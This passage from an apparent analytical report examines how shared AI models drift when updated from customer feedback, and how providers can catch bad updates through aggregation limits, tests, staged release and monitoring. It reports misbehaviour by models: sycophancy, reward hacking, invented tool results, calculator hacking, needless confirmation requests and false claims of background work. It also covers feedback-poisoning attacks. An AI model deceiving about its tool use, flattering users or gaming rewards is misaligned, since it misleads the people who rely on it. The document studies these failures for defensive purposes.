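Here b is the new drift that each update adds, and g is the factor by which the update multiplies the existing drift. If retraining and corrections remove some existing drift, g is below 1. If the model learns from its own drifted answers, as in the goblin loop, g can be above 1.

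Suppose each update multiplies the existing drift by g = 0.8 and then adds b = 1. Starting from zero, drift rises to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and levels off at 5, where each update removes as much drift as it adds. This level is the solution to x = 0.8x + 1, or b/(1 − g) in general. If g is 1 or more, no such level exists and the drift keeps growing.

| Number of updates | Drift with g = 0.8 | Drift with g = 1 | Drift with g = 1.1 |
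|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |

Suppose the developer compares each version only with the one before it and blocks any update that adds more than 1.5 units of drift. With g = 0.8 or g = 1, no update adds more than 1 unit, so the developer never blocks one, even after 20 units have built up with g = 1. With g = 1.1, the sixth update adds 1.6 units and is blocked. But the version in use already has 6.1 units of drift, so blocking the update, or even going back one version, leaves most of the drift in place. OpenAI may have left earlier drift in place in a similar way when it restored the March version of GPT-4o.

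How quickly a shared model drifts depends on how often it is updated. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Cursor reports releasing updates as often as every five hours.

The model also shows why removing the cause of drift may not be enough. If the developer repairs the reward, b falls to zero. With g = 0.8, the existing drift then takes 11 more updates to fall below a tenth of its size. With g = 1 it stays the same size, and with g above 1 it continues to grow. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward, which lowers b, and filtered the training data, which lowers g.

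Drift can't grow without limit, because no model can agree with false claims more than 100% of the time. The formula from Shapira and colleagues gives a more realistic curve. They analyse a single round of training, but if a developer repeated it, starting each time from the latest version, and agreement kept its 1.5-fold advantage, each round would multiply the odds of agreement (the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing) by 1.5. In terms of the logarithm of the odds, this is the compounding model with g = 1. A model that started by agreeing with a false claim in 0.1% of its answers would reach 0.8% after five rounds, 5.5% after ten, 30% after fifteen and 77% after twenty. For the first ten rounds, the fault would be uncommon enough to pass for an occasional mistake.

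OpenAI's reports don't contain enough data to estimate g for either GPT-4o or the GPT-5 models. A developer could also change the reward or the data between updates, which would change g and b. The illustration therefore shows what could happen if a developer checks only the latest step, not how fast any actual product drifts.

### Whether one user's votes can change the model for everyone

In the refund example, one shop among thousands barely changes a global model, because training averages over everyone's feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that this protection can fail when a user sets out to influence the model. In their experiments, a user who could only write messages and vote on the replies changed what a feedback-trained model later told other people. The changes included false factual claims. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed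 about the same, so a developer who relied on such a test would not have noticed the changes.

The experiments used two small, openly available models with about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. In multiple-choice tests, about 100 examples from the user were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the effect remained strong when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. Open-ended answers, which are closer to normal use, were much harder to change in two of the three subject areas. In one preliminary test, the model gave the intended answer only 16% of the time, even though the user's examples made up half of a training set of 10,000.

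The results also depend on how votes enter training. Hillel and colleagues assumed that the developer trains the model directly on the user's conversations and votes, mixed with ordinary feedback. A commercial provider might limit what one account can contribute, discard unusual votes or have people review the data. The researchers couldn't test such safeguards. OpenAI describes the votes in its April 2025 update as one of several reward signals. Hillel and colleagues therefore found a weakness in a training method, but not in any deployed product.

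For pooling, the most important result from Hillel and colleagues is that the number of examples from the user mattered more than their share of the data. They suggest that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other topics, so it doesn't cancel consistent feedback on one topic. If so, averaging protects customers only where others give contrary feedback about the same thing. Thousands of shops handle refunds, so feedback from other shops would counter one shop's refund rule. But if one customer supplies nearly all the feedback on an unusual product, very little would counter it, and hardly anyone else could notice the change.

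### Drift in agents that carry out tasks

The flattery and goblin cases were not measured failures of agents at their work. There appears to be no public, well-documented case in which an update learned from customers made agents fail at their tasks across many customers. The nearest examples are the two reward hacks that Composer learned from live feedback, but Cursor didn't report how many tasks failed because of them. This absence is only weak reassurance, because few companies describe how their agents learn from customers, and a provider has little reason to publish failures that its customers haven't noticed.

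A drift towards agreement could do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single exchanges with an agent-like setting, in which a model receives feedback, reconsiders and revises its answer several times. Across six models, sycophantic behaviour was 12.8 percentage points more common in the agent-like setting, and accuracy was 6.3 points lower. These laboratory tests of existing models show that agents can be more vulnerable to sycophancy, but they did not test whether learning from customers makes agents sycophantic.

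OpenAI has published better evidence on how a tool-using model changes between releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. One of them, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for information, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The table shows how often this and three other faults occurred with two later models.

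| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Two of these faults became about three times as common, while the other two became much rarer. Williams and colleagues had forecast an increase in invented tool results almost exactly, at 198.2. They forecast 1.7 for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low, mainly because their simulation didn't match the real environment closely enough. OpenAI had a release check for GPT-5.4 that covered what appears to be the same behaviour. A fault can therefore become more common even when the developer knows about it and tests for it.

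Williams and colleagues don't attribute any of these changes to learning from customers. Their data also exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, so the rates for business customers' agents could be quite different.

Faults this rare are easier to find in many customers' records than in one customer's. If each task counts as one response, a customer with 100 tasks a day would see calculator hacking about once every 91 days at GPT-5.2's rate and once every 28 days at GPT-5.4's. Few customers would recognise this as a threefold increase, especially since the answer may look as if it came from a genuine search. OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 would contain roughly 250 cases, enough to measure the change reliably.

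Even with that much data, a change between models may be hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. A provider that watches only the weekly figures could mistake real drift for normal variation.

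## How far do failures coincide, and compared with what?

If a shared model has a fault, each copy fails when it meets a situation that triggers the fault, so the copies don't all fail at once. Two collisions between driverless Waymo cars and the same truck illustrate this.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup stayed out of line with the tow truck. Neither car carried passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo later filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 units and estimates that all of them had the defect.

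Hundreds of cars therefore had the fault, but only two collisions led to the recall, presumably because few cars ever meet a truck towed that way. A later Waymo recall involved a more common trigger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that could start moving while a stopped school bus was still flashing its lights, if the software determined that they were in the bus's way. A fault in how support agents handle refunds would be triggered even more often, since shops receive refund requests every day. In both recalls, copies of one model repeated its error, and the error did not spread through learning across customers.

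### How often language models make the same mistakes

Benchmarks allow a broader measurement, because many models answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
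|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, models agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

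Some models from different companies were almost interchangeable. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer that buys from two vendors to spread its risk could end up buying nearly the same model twice.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between the records of right and wrong answers of two agents running on the same model. It tested four small open models on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question offered one correct and one incorrect answer.

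| Agents compared | Error correlation | Effective number of independent agents, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Mistral 7B | 0.833 | 1.18 |
| Both on GLM-4 9B | 0.682 | 1.40 |
| Both on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.614 | 1.53 |
| Both on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 1.59 |
| Same model, average | 0.679 | 1.42 |
| Different models, average | 0.396 | 2.19 |

Ten Llama agents also traded in a simulated prediction market. They took turns, saw the current price (the market's estimate of the probability that an answer was right) and bought when their own confidence was higher. The market's answer was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The market's figure has a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show that using ten agents helped or hurt. Markets with 5 to 40 agents were correct 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, and their effective number of agents stayed below 1.5.

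A benchmark of misconceptions may exaggerate these correlations, because models can learn the same myths from the same web pages. But failures can be even more strongly correlated among agents that carry out longer tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the failure rates of the two agents running on the same model imply an error correlation of about 0.92.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or automated judges prefer. They compared published versions of the same model from before and after this training. For Tulu 3, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. They argue that preference training concentrates a model's output on the favoured answers, so copies that used to give different answers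 now agree.

A higher correlation doesn't always mean more joint failures. If two agents each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation r, then

probability that both fail = p² + r × p(1 − p)

In the larger Tulu model, preference training also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%. By this formula, the share of questions that two copies both got wrong fell from about 20% to 18%, even though the correlation rose. In the smaller model, accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.7%, and that share increased from about 25% to 29%. Judging whether an update made joint failures more common therefore requires the failure rate as well as the correlation.

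Commercial AI services were failing on the same inputs before today's language models. Toups and colleagues examined services that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft sold between 2020 and 2022 for recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of text. On one set of spoken digits, three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but all three actually failed on 12.9%. Across eleven datasets, a failure by the most accurate service raised the probability that the other two also failed by about 37 percentage points. A failure by the least accurate service raised it by about 16 points, because weak services also fail on easy cases.

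### What hard tasks alone can explain

Each of these comparisons assumes that independent models would fail on the same question only by chance. But some questions are harder than others, and this alone can make failures coincide.

Suppose a quarter of all tasks are hard and an agent fails 70% of them, while it fails only 10% of the easy ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 25%. Now give the same tasks to a second agent with the same failure rates, and suppose that neither agent's result on a given task affects the other's. Both fail on

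0.25 × 0.7² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 13% of tasks

If failures were unrelated across all tasks, two agents would both fail on 0.25², or 6.25%, of tasks instead of 13%. The error correlation is (0.13 − 0.0625) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.36, close to the 0.396 that Begin and colleagues found between different models. But the agents' failures are independent within the hard tasks and within the easy tasks.

The same argument applies to wrong answers. Suppose each question on a four-option test has one tempting wrong answer, which a model picks 75% of the time when it errs, and two others, which it picks 12.5% of the time each. Two independent models that both err would then choose the same wrong answer in 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of cases, close to the 60% on Helm.

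Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the same two leaderboards. They used a model from the theory of exams:

probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ is the easiness of item i, aᵢ measures how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each item is one answer option, and a model gets it right by choosing a correct option or leaving an incorrect one unchosen. The researchers fitted this formula to the answers and measured how strongly the errors it left unexplained were correlated between models. When they treated all items as equally easy, they found strong correlations, as earlier studies had. Most of the correlation disappeared once they let easiness vary, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

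This doesn't prove that the models' errors are unrelated, because the estimate of difficulty comes from the same models. If every model in a sample fails a question, the analysis classifies the question as hard, even if it is hard only for those models. Testing only agents with the same bad refund update, for example, would make refund questions look hard in general. When Jo and colleagues restricted the Helm analysis to OpenAI's models, those models appeared to have no excess correlation, but it emerged as other companies' models were added. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

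Copies of one model are the extreme case. Two copies answering a question separately differ only by chance, so their results are independent once the question's difficulty for that model is known. A baseline that includes this difficulty would reduce the correlation from 0.679 to zero, though the copies would still fail together just as often.

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently detailed baseline can explain away any correlation. With two agents, such a baseline could sort tasks into four kinds: those both agents get right, those only the first gets right, those only the second gets right, and those both get wrong. Within each kind the results are fixed, so knowing one agent's result doesn't help predict the other's. They therefore recommend deciding in advance what a baseline may explain, choosing a varied set of models and questions, and checking whether the conclusion holds under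 several reasonable baselines.

In the researchers' own check, the HuggingFace models formed two clusters that matched who had built the models better than which subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture. For Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to work.

Toups and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They kept simple independence as their baseline because what counts as hard depends on who is attempting the task. Difficulty alone would explain their results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average for every service. The services also failed together on photographs of faces that human annotators had agreed about. People also fail together, however. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than those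 of two models did.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A provider planning its support staffing should count all joint failures, whatever their cause, because a customer with a failed task needs help even if the task was hard. A customer considering a second vendor as a backup should compare how often agents from the two vendors fail together with how often two copies from one vendor do. Pooling should be judged against a set of agents that learn separately from the same starting point.

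### Whether shared errors pass to people

A person who reviews an agent's work can stop an error that agents share from doing harm, unless the reviewer has come to make the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this effect in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single source.

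That conclusion needs a better baseline, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two programs assign each question an independent random probability between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each program's guesses have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The real models were much better than random guessing, so the example doesn't show that their errors were unrelated. But a correlation of 0.77 on this measure isn't strong evidence of a shared bias. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

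Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's human forecasters moved towards what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. But they were also moving towards the truth, and once the analysis accounted for that, it found no statistically significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so a small effect remains possible. These forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Shop employees who check an agent's answers in a hurry might rely on it more.

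Spiro suggests that the models instead picked up existing human biases from their training text. Before ChatGPT, the forecasters' biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. This explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding, because with only five topics, neither correlation was statistically significant.

### What learning across customers adds

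All these studies measure errors that existing models share, so a figure such as the correlation of 0.679 does not measure how much pooling adds.

The benchmarks also give every model the same question, whereas two shops' agents receive different requests on any given day. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the error correlation on the same task was 0.36. If each shop received its own random mix of tasks, one shop's failures would be independent of another's, because a hard task at one wouldn't make a hard task at the other more likely. A bad update, however, raises the failure rate at every shop from the moment of release. A benchmark correlation is therefore a poor guide to how many customers' agents will fail on the same day.

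An experiment could measure the addition directly:

1. Give every customer an agent on the same base model, and randomly assign groups of similar customers to one of three arrangements: no updates, separate learning or pooled learning.
2. Use the same training method, reward signal and release dates for separate and pooled learning.
3. After each update, record failures on the customers' own tasks and on a common set of test tasks.
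4. For each pair of customers in a group, calculate how often both fail in the same period.

The contribution of pooling is the joint failure rate under pooled learning minus the rate under separate learning. The difference in that rate between separate learning and no updates would measure the effect of a common reward signal alone, which might, for example, teach each agent separately to promise refunds.

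The experiment would also have to report how often each agent fails. Suppose agents that learn separately each fail 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, while pooled agents each fail 8% of the time with a correlation of 0.3. Two agents would then both fail about 2.8% of the time in either case, because pooling makes failures more correlated but less common.

Rare faults would be hard to study this way. A bad update hits a whole pool at once, so a pool of 1,000 customers provides only one observation of it. If one update in a thousand is bad, a single pool would need about 3,000 updates for a 95% chance of at least one bad update. At Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours, that would take about 20 months. Running several pools in parallel would shorten the wait, but each would learn from fewer customers.

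None of the studies described above made this comparison. Bommasani and colleagues came closest, comparing classifiers trained on shared records with classifiers trained on separate ones. They trained each classifier once, so their results don't cover repeated updates or feedback from users.

### Using different models

With the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured and a failure rate of 30%, using different models instead of copies of one would remove less than half of the joint failures beyond those expected by chance. Two agents on the same model would both fail on about 23% of questions and two on different models on about 17%, compared with 9% if their failures were independent.

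Errors can also become less correlated without a change of model. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the model's choice of words more random had a similar effect up to a point. At the highest setting tested, the correlation dropped to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. This randomness mostly makes copies less likely to fail together, which helps a firm that compares several answers but not a customer with only one agent.

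Using different models may also help less as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In their simulation, each of 20 firms ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference.

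Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This happened most with models from the grader's own company or family, but also with others. A provider that has one model review another's update could miss the errors the two models share.

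Vendors' improvements do not necessarily reach the cases where customers most need an alternative. Toups and colleagues found that when one of three competing services improved, an average of 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on cases that the other two also got wrong, but such cases made up only 10% of its corrections. In one year, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 78 errors that all three services had made on a set of Chinese reviews, and introduced 78 new ones.

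For a provider, the main benefit of using several base models may be that each fault reaches fewer customers. If half the customers use one model and half use another, an error that occurs in only one model affects only half of them. But the provider then has to test and maintain two models, and each learns from half as much data. The provider can avoid that loss of data by training both models on all customers' records, but then a fault in the records can reach both.

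### Training for fewer joint errors

Cohen and colleagues ask whether better training can reduce joint errors when every model has to learn from the same dataset. They consider k models that each answer yes or no, and the probability that all k are wrong about the same case. If each model learns from its own independent dataset and is wrong about the case with probability q, all k are wrong with probability qᵏ, which is 0.1% for three models with q = 0.1. They ask how close a provider can get to this probability with shared data.

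The answer depends on why the models fail. Sometimes the cause is chance in the training process, such as the random starting values of the weights. Retraining on the same data with new random values can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods that are *pointwise replicable*, which means that, with the random values held fixed, models trained on two different samples from the same population give the same answer to any given case with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets

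probability that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and three models, the limit is 0.21³, or about 0.9%, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. Joint errors shrink exponentially as k grows, though more slowly than with independent data.

Known training methods with this property need a very large dataset. Its size grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², which is 100 million when ρ = 0.0001. Collecting three independent datasets takes only three times as much data as collecting one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason.

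In other cases, the models fail because the data lacks the relevant information, as in the earlier example of a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing that group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a provider must multiply its data by an amount proportional to log(1/γ) to reduce the probability of joint error to γ.

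A provider with a fixed amount of data could instead split it and train a separate model on each part. Cohen and colleagues show that, when some available rule fits the data perfectly, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed limit on how often both are wrong than one model trained on all the data and used twice. The guarantee improves only by a logarithmic factor, and each model is likely to be less accurate because it is trained on half the data. A provider with a pooled agent would have to divide customers into groups that learn separately. A mistake learned in one group would not spread to the others, but customers within a group would still share failures, and new customers would have fewer others to learn from.

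These proofs concern yes-or-no answers fixed in advance, not agents that change with every update. They also assume that the models share only the data. Cohen and colleagues warn that models built on a shared base model can fail together. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for some kind of request, and every agent built on it then fails such requests. The chance that three agents all fail is 10% if they share that base model, but 0.1% if their base models were trained independently. Retraining only the agents generally can't remove the blind spot, however carefully the provider separates its customers' data.

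## Can a bad update be stopped before everyone inherits it?

A provider can catch and stop a bad update at several points between collecting customers' data and releasing the new version to everyone. Each check catches only some kinds of faults.

| Point in the process | Check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining customers' data | Limit on each customer's influence | Extreme contributions from a few customers | A mistake that most customers share |
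| Before release | Fixed tests | Faults the provider has thought of | Faults that no test covers |
| First customers | Staged release | Large, common faults that show quickly | Rare, slow or pleasing faults |
| First customers and later | Monitoring by customer group | Faults in a group the provider tracks | Faults in a group nobody has defined |
| After release | Rollback | Further harm from a fault someone has found | Harm already done |

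### Limiting one customer's influence

Most research on this check comes from *federated learning*, in which each customer trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the provider only the resulting weight changes. The provider combines these changes, usually by averaging them, and sends everyone the result. A provider that trains on pooled records could apply the same limits to each customer's changes by calculating them separately. These limits matter because one persistent user's votes can alter what a model tells everyone, as Hilel and colleagues showed.

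Suppose five shops each send a change to the same weight: 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42. The 42 could come from an attack, a software fault or an unusual month.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined change |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 42) / 5 | 10 |
| Clipping at 5 | (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 5) / 5 | 2.6 |
| Median | middle value of 1, 2, 2, 3, 42 | 2 |

*Clipping* shrinks any change that exceeds a limit c. With N customers, no single customer can then move the average by more than 2c/N, which is 2 in this example. The median is the middle value, so it would still be 2 if the last shop had sent 42,000. It stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the contributions are corrupt. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in its analysis.

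Search engines can learn from users' clicks much as agents learn from customers' reactions. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated ten participants who jointly trained a search ranking in this way. In one attack, between one and four participants clicked mostly on irrelevant results. Taking the median of the participants' contributions did not significantly improve the ranking when there was one attacker. With three or four, it didn't help when honest users' clicks were noisy. Krum, which keeps only the contribution closest to its neighbours, worked better on most datasets once there were at least two attackers.

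When nobody attacked, however, both Krum and the median produced worse search results than plain averaging, because they ignore much of what honest participants contribute. Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, found a similar drop in quality on other datasets. Wang and Zuccon suggest turning such defences on only during an attack, but a provider would need a reliable way to recognise one.

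More recent experiments show that the result depends on the kind of fault. *FedReason* (Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) trained an image classifier with ten participants. In one test, three participants reversed and tripled their changes. In another, the three trained normally but on wrong labels. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed changes | Wrong labels |
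|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |

The median did far better than averaging when changes were reversed, but worse when labels were wrong. The wrong-label test is closer to the refund problem, because the harmful changes come from ordinary training on data that is misleading for everyone else. FLTrust did well in both tests. It calculates its own change from a small set of trusted examples, then gives more weight to participants whose changes point the same way. Each figure averages only two or three runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

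Li and colleagues tested small language models with 200 participants. Attackers trained their copies to predict random words. The table shows *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Rule | GPT-style, no attack | GPT-style, 40% attackers | LLaMA-style, no attack | LLaMA-style, 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,243 | 1,591 | 213 | 287 |
| Median | 1,485 | 1,751 | 219 | 255 |
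| Clipping | 1,809 | 2,684 | 243 | 350 |

On the LLaMA-style model, the median did only slightly worse than averaging when there was no attack, and better when there were many attackers. On the GPT-style model, it did worse than averaging even when 40% of participants attacked. Clipping did worse than averaging in all 30 combinations of model, data and number of attackers, perhaps because it also slowed learning from honest participants.

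Li and colleagues' own method compares the changes participants make to a small part of the model and excludes a group that stands out. It kept the GPT-style model's perplexity at 1,282 when 40% of participants were attackers. Without an attack, it worsened performance by about 1% or less in five of the six settings and by 12% in the sixth. The method relies on attackers being a minority and not disguising their changes.

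These tests involved deliberate attackers and models far smaller than a commercial agent. They are weaker evidence about the usual situation in pooling, where customers are honest but their practices differ. Median-type rules and Krum are a poor fit there because they assume that honest contributions look alike. *LEAN* (2026) calls these rules' brittleness to legitimate differences in data a critical weakness.

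Ruzbahani and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes the rule for combining participants' changes, and they saw honest participants lose influence. In one run, the rule repeatedly reduced the weight of a participant whose images nearly all belonged to one class. The language model described this participant as "the honest single-class-9 holder" but kept the rule. In another test, a version of the classifier reached 79% accuracy in one run and 54% in another, and the researchers traced the lower accuracy to the exclusion of two honest participants. A shop that inspects goods before paying refunds could lose influence in the same way.

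The median also fails when most customers push the model in the same wrong direction. Suppose buyers' reactions at 600 of 1,000 shops push a weight by +2 towards falsely promising a same-day refund, while complaints at the other 400 push it by −3. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the weight doesn't change. The median is +2, and clipping at 2 gives an average of +0.4. Both defences would make the false promise more likely, because they reduce or ignore the extra strength of the minority's objections.

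Such a majority is plausible because, according to *UPSHIFT* (2026), users may favour unwarranted confidence, sycophancy or unsafe content. Limits on individual influence can protect customers from a few unusual contributors, but a provider needs some other source of correct answers to catch a mistake that most contributors share.

### Fixed tests before release

The provider can test each new version on a fixed set of tasks with known correct results before any customer receives it. For refunds, the set might include one shop that pays immediately and another that inspects the goods first. A version that promises same-day refunds at both shops would fail, even if buyers liked the promise.

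Fixed tests are also efficient, because both versions attempt the same tasks. An update that breaks 0.5% of tasks and changes nothing else would break about eight in a set of 1,600. The provider would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least six newly broken tasks, which is enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if none are newly fixed. Real agents need larger sets or repeated runs, because the same version may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time.

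The test set can miss faults that its tasks don't cover. If no task involves a shop that inspects returns, the tests can't show that the update mishandles such shops. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic passed OpenAI's checks partly because none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and block releases over behaviour problems, even when user metrics look good. These changes help catch sycophancy in later updates, but a new kind of fault would still have no test.

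A provider can reduce this problem by taking test tasks from many kinds of customers and adding every fault it finds to the tests. It should also compare each version with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one, because a series of small changes can each pass when compared only with the version before.

### Staged release and the number of tasks it needs

A staged release limits how many customers a fault can reach while the provider looks for it. In the earlier example, a bad update made the agents of all 1,000 customers fail on the same day, and the provider had enough staff to handle only 25 failures. If ten customers had received the update first, the staff would have faced those ten failures and about nine ordinary ones. The cause would also have been obvious, because every agent on the new version would have failed.

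A fault that affects few customers is much harder to see. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 30% at shops that inspect returned goods before paying, and changes nothing elsewhere. These shops make up 2% of customers and handle 2% of tasks. The overall failure rate rises only slightly:

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, the provider can compare n tasks on the old version with n tasks on the new one. The number it needs in each arm of the comparison is approximately

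n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The expression in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks. For a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the provider needs about 31,200 tasks in each arm.

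If each of 1,000 shops gives its agent 100 tasks a day, a first stage with 5% of shops produces 5,000 tasks a day. Comparing these shops with an equally large group on the old version would require 31,200 tasks on the new version, which would take more than six days and cause about 156 extra failures. Releasing the update to everyone would cause about 500 extra failures a day. Using all the remaining shops as the comparison would shorten the test to about three and a half days.

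These figures are optimistic, partly because the formula treats tasks as independent, while tasks from one shop tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.05, 100 tasks from one shop carry only as much information as about 17 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of independent agents.

The first stage may also include none of the affected shops. If the provider picks 50 of the 1,000 shops at random, there is a 35% chance that it picks none of the 20 that inspect returns. In that case, the first stage can't reveal the fault however long it lasts. Choosing some shops of each known kind would avoid this.

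OpenAI has said it may add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before its release. Volunteers may describe a fault that no metric covers, but they may not resemble the customers a bad update would harm.

### Monitoring by customer group

The same fault is easy to detect if the provider looks only at the shops that inspect returns. Their failure rate rises from 5% to 30%, and the formula gives 33 tasks in each arm. The formula's approximation is rough for so few tasks, and a more careful test would need around 40, still far fewer than 31,200.

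The provider doesn't have to define the group perfectly. The table compares three ways of looking at the same update. The last column shows how many tasks the provider would have to collect across all customers to get enough of them from the group.

| Group the provider examines | Failure rate after the update | Tasks needed from the group, per arm | Tasks from all customers, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
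| All customers | 5.5% | 31,200 | 31,200 |
| A tenth of customers, including all affected shops | 10% | 432 | 4,320 |
| Only the affected shops | 30% | 33 | 1,650 |

However, the provider has to choose the group before it looks at the results. If it examines 50 groups and allows a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, even when the update has changed nothing.

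It can correct for this by dividing the permitted risk by 50, which leaves 0.1% per group. Detecting the rise from 5% to 30% then takes 71 tasks per group in each arm. With 50 groups of equal size, each arm needs 3,550 tasks, about a ninth of the number needed to detect the overall change.

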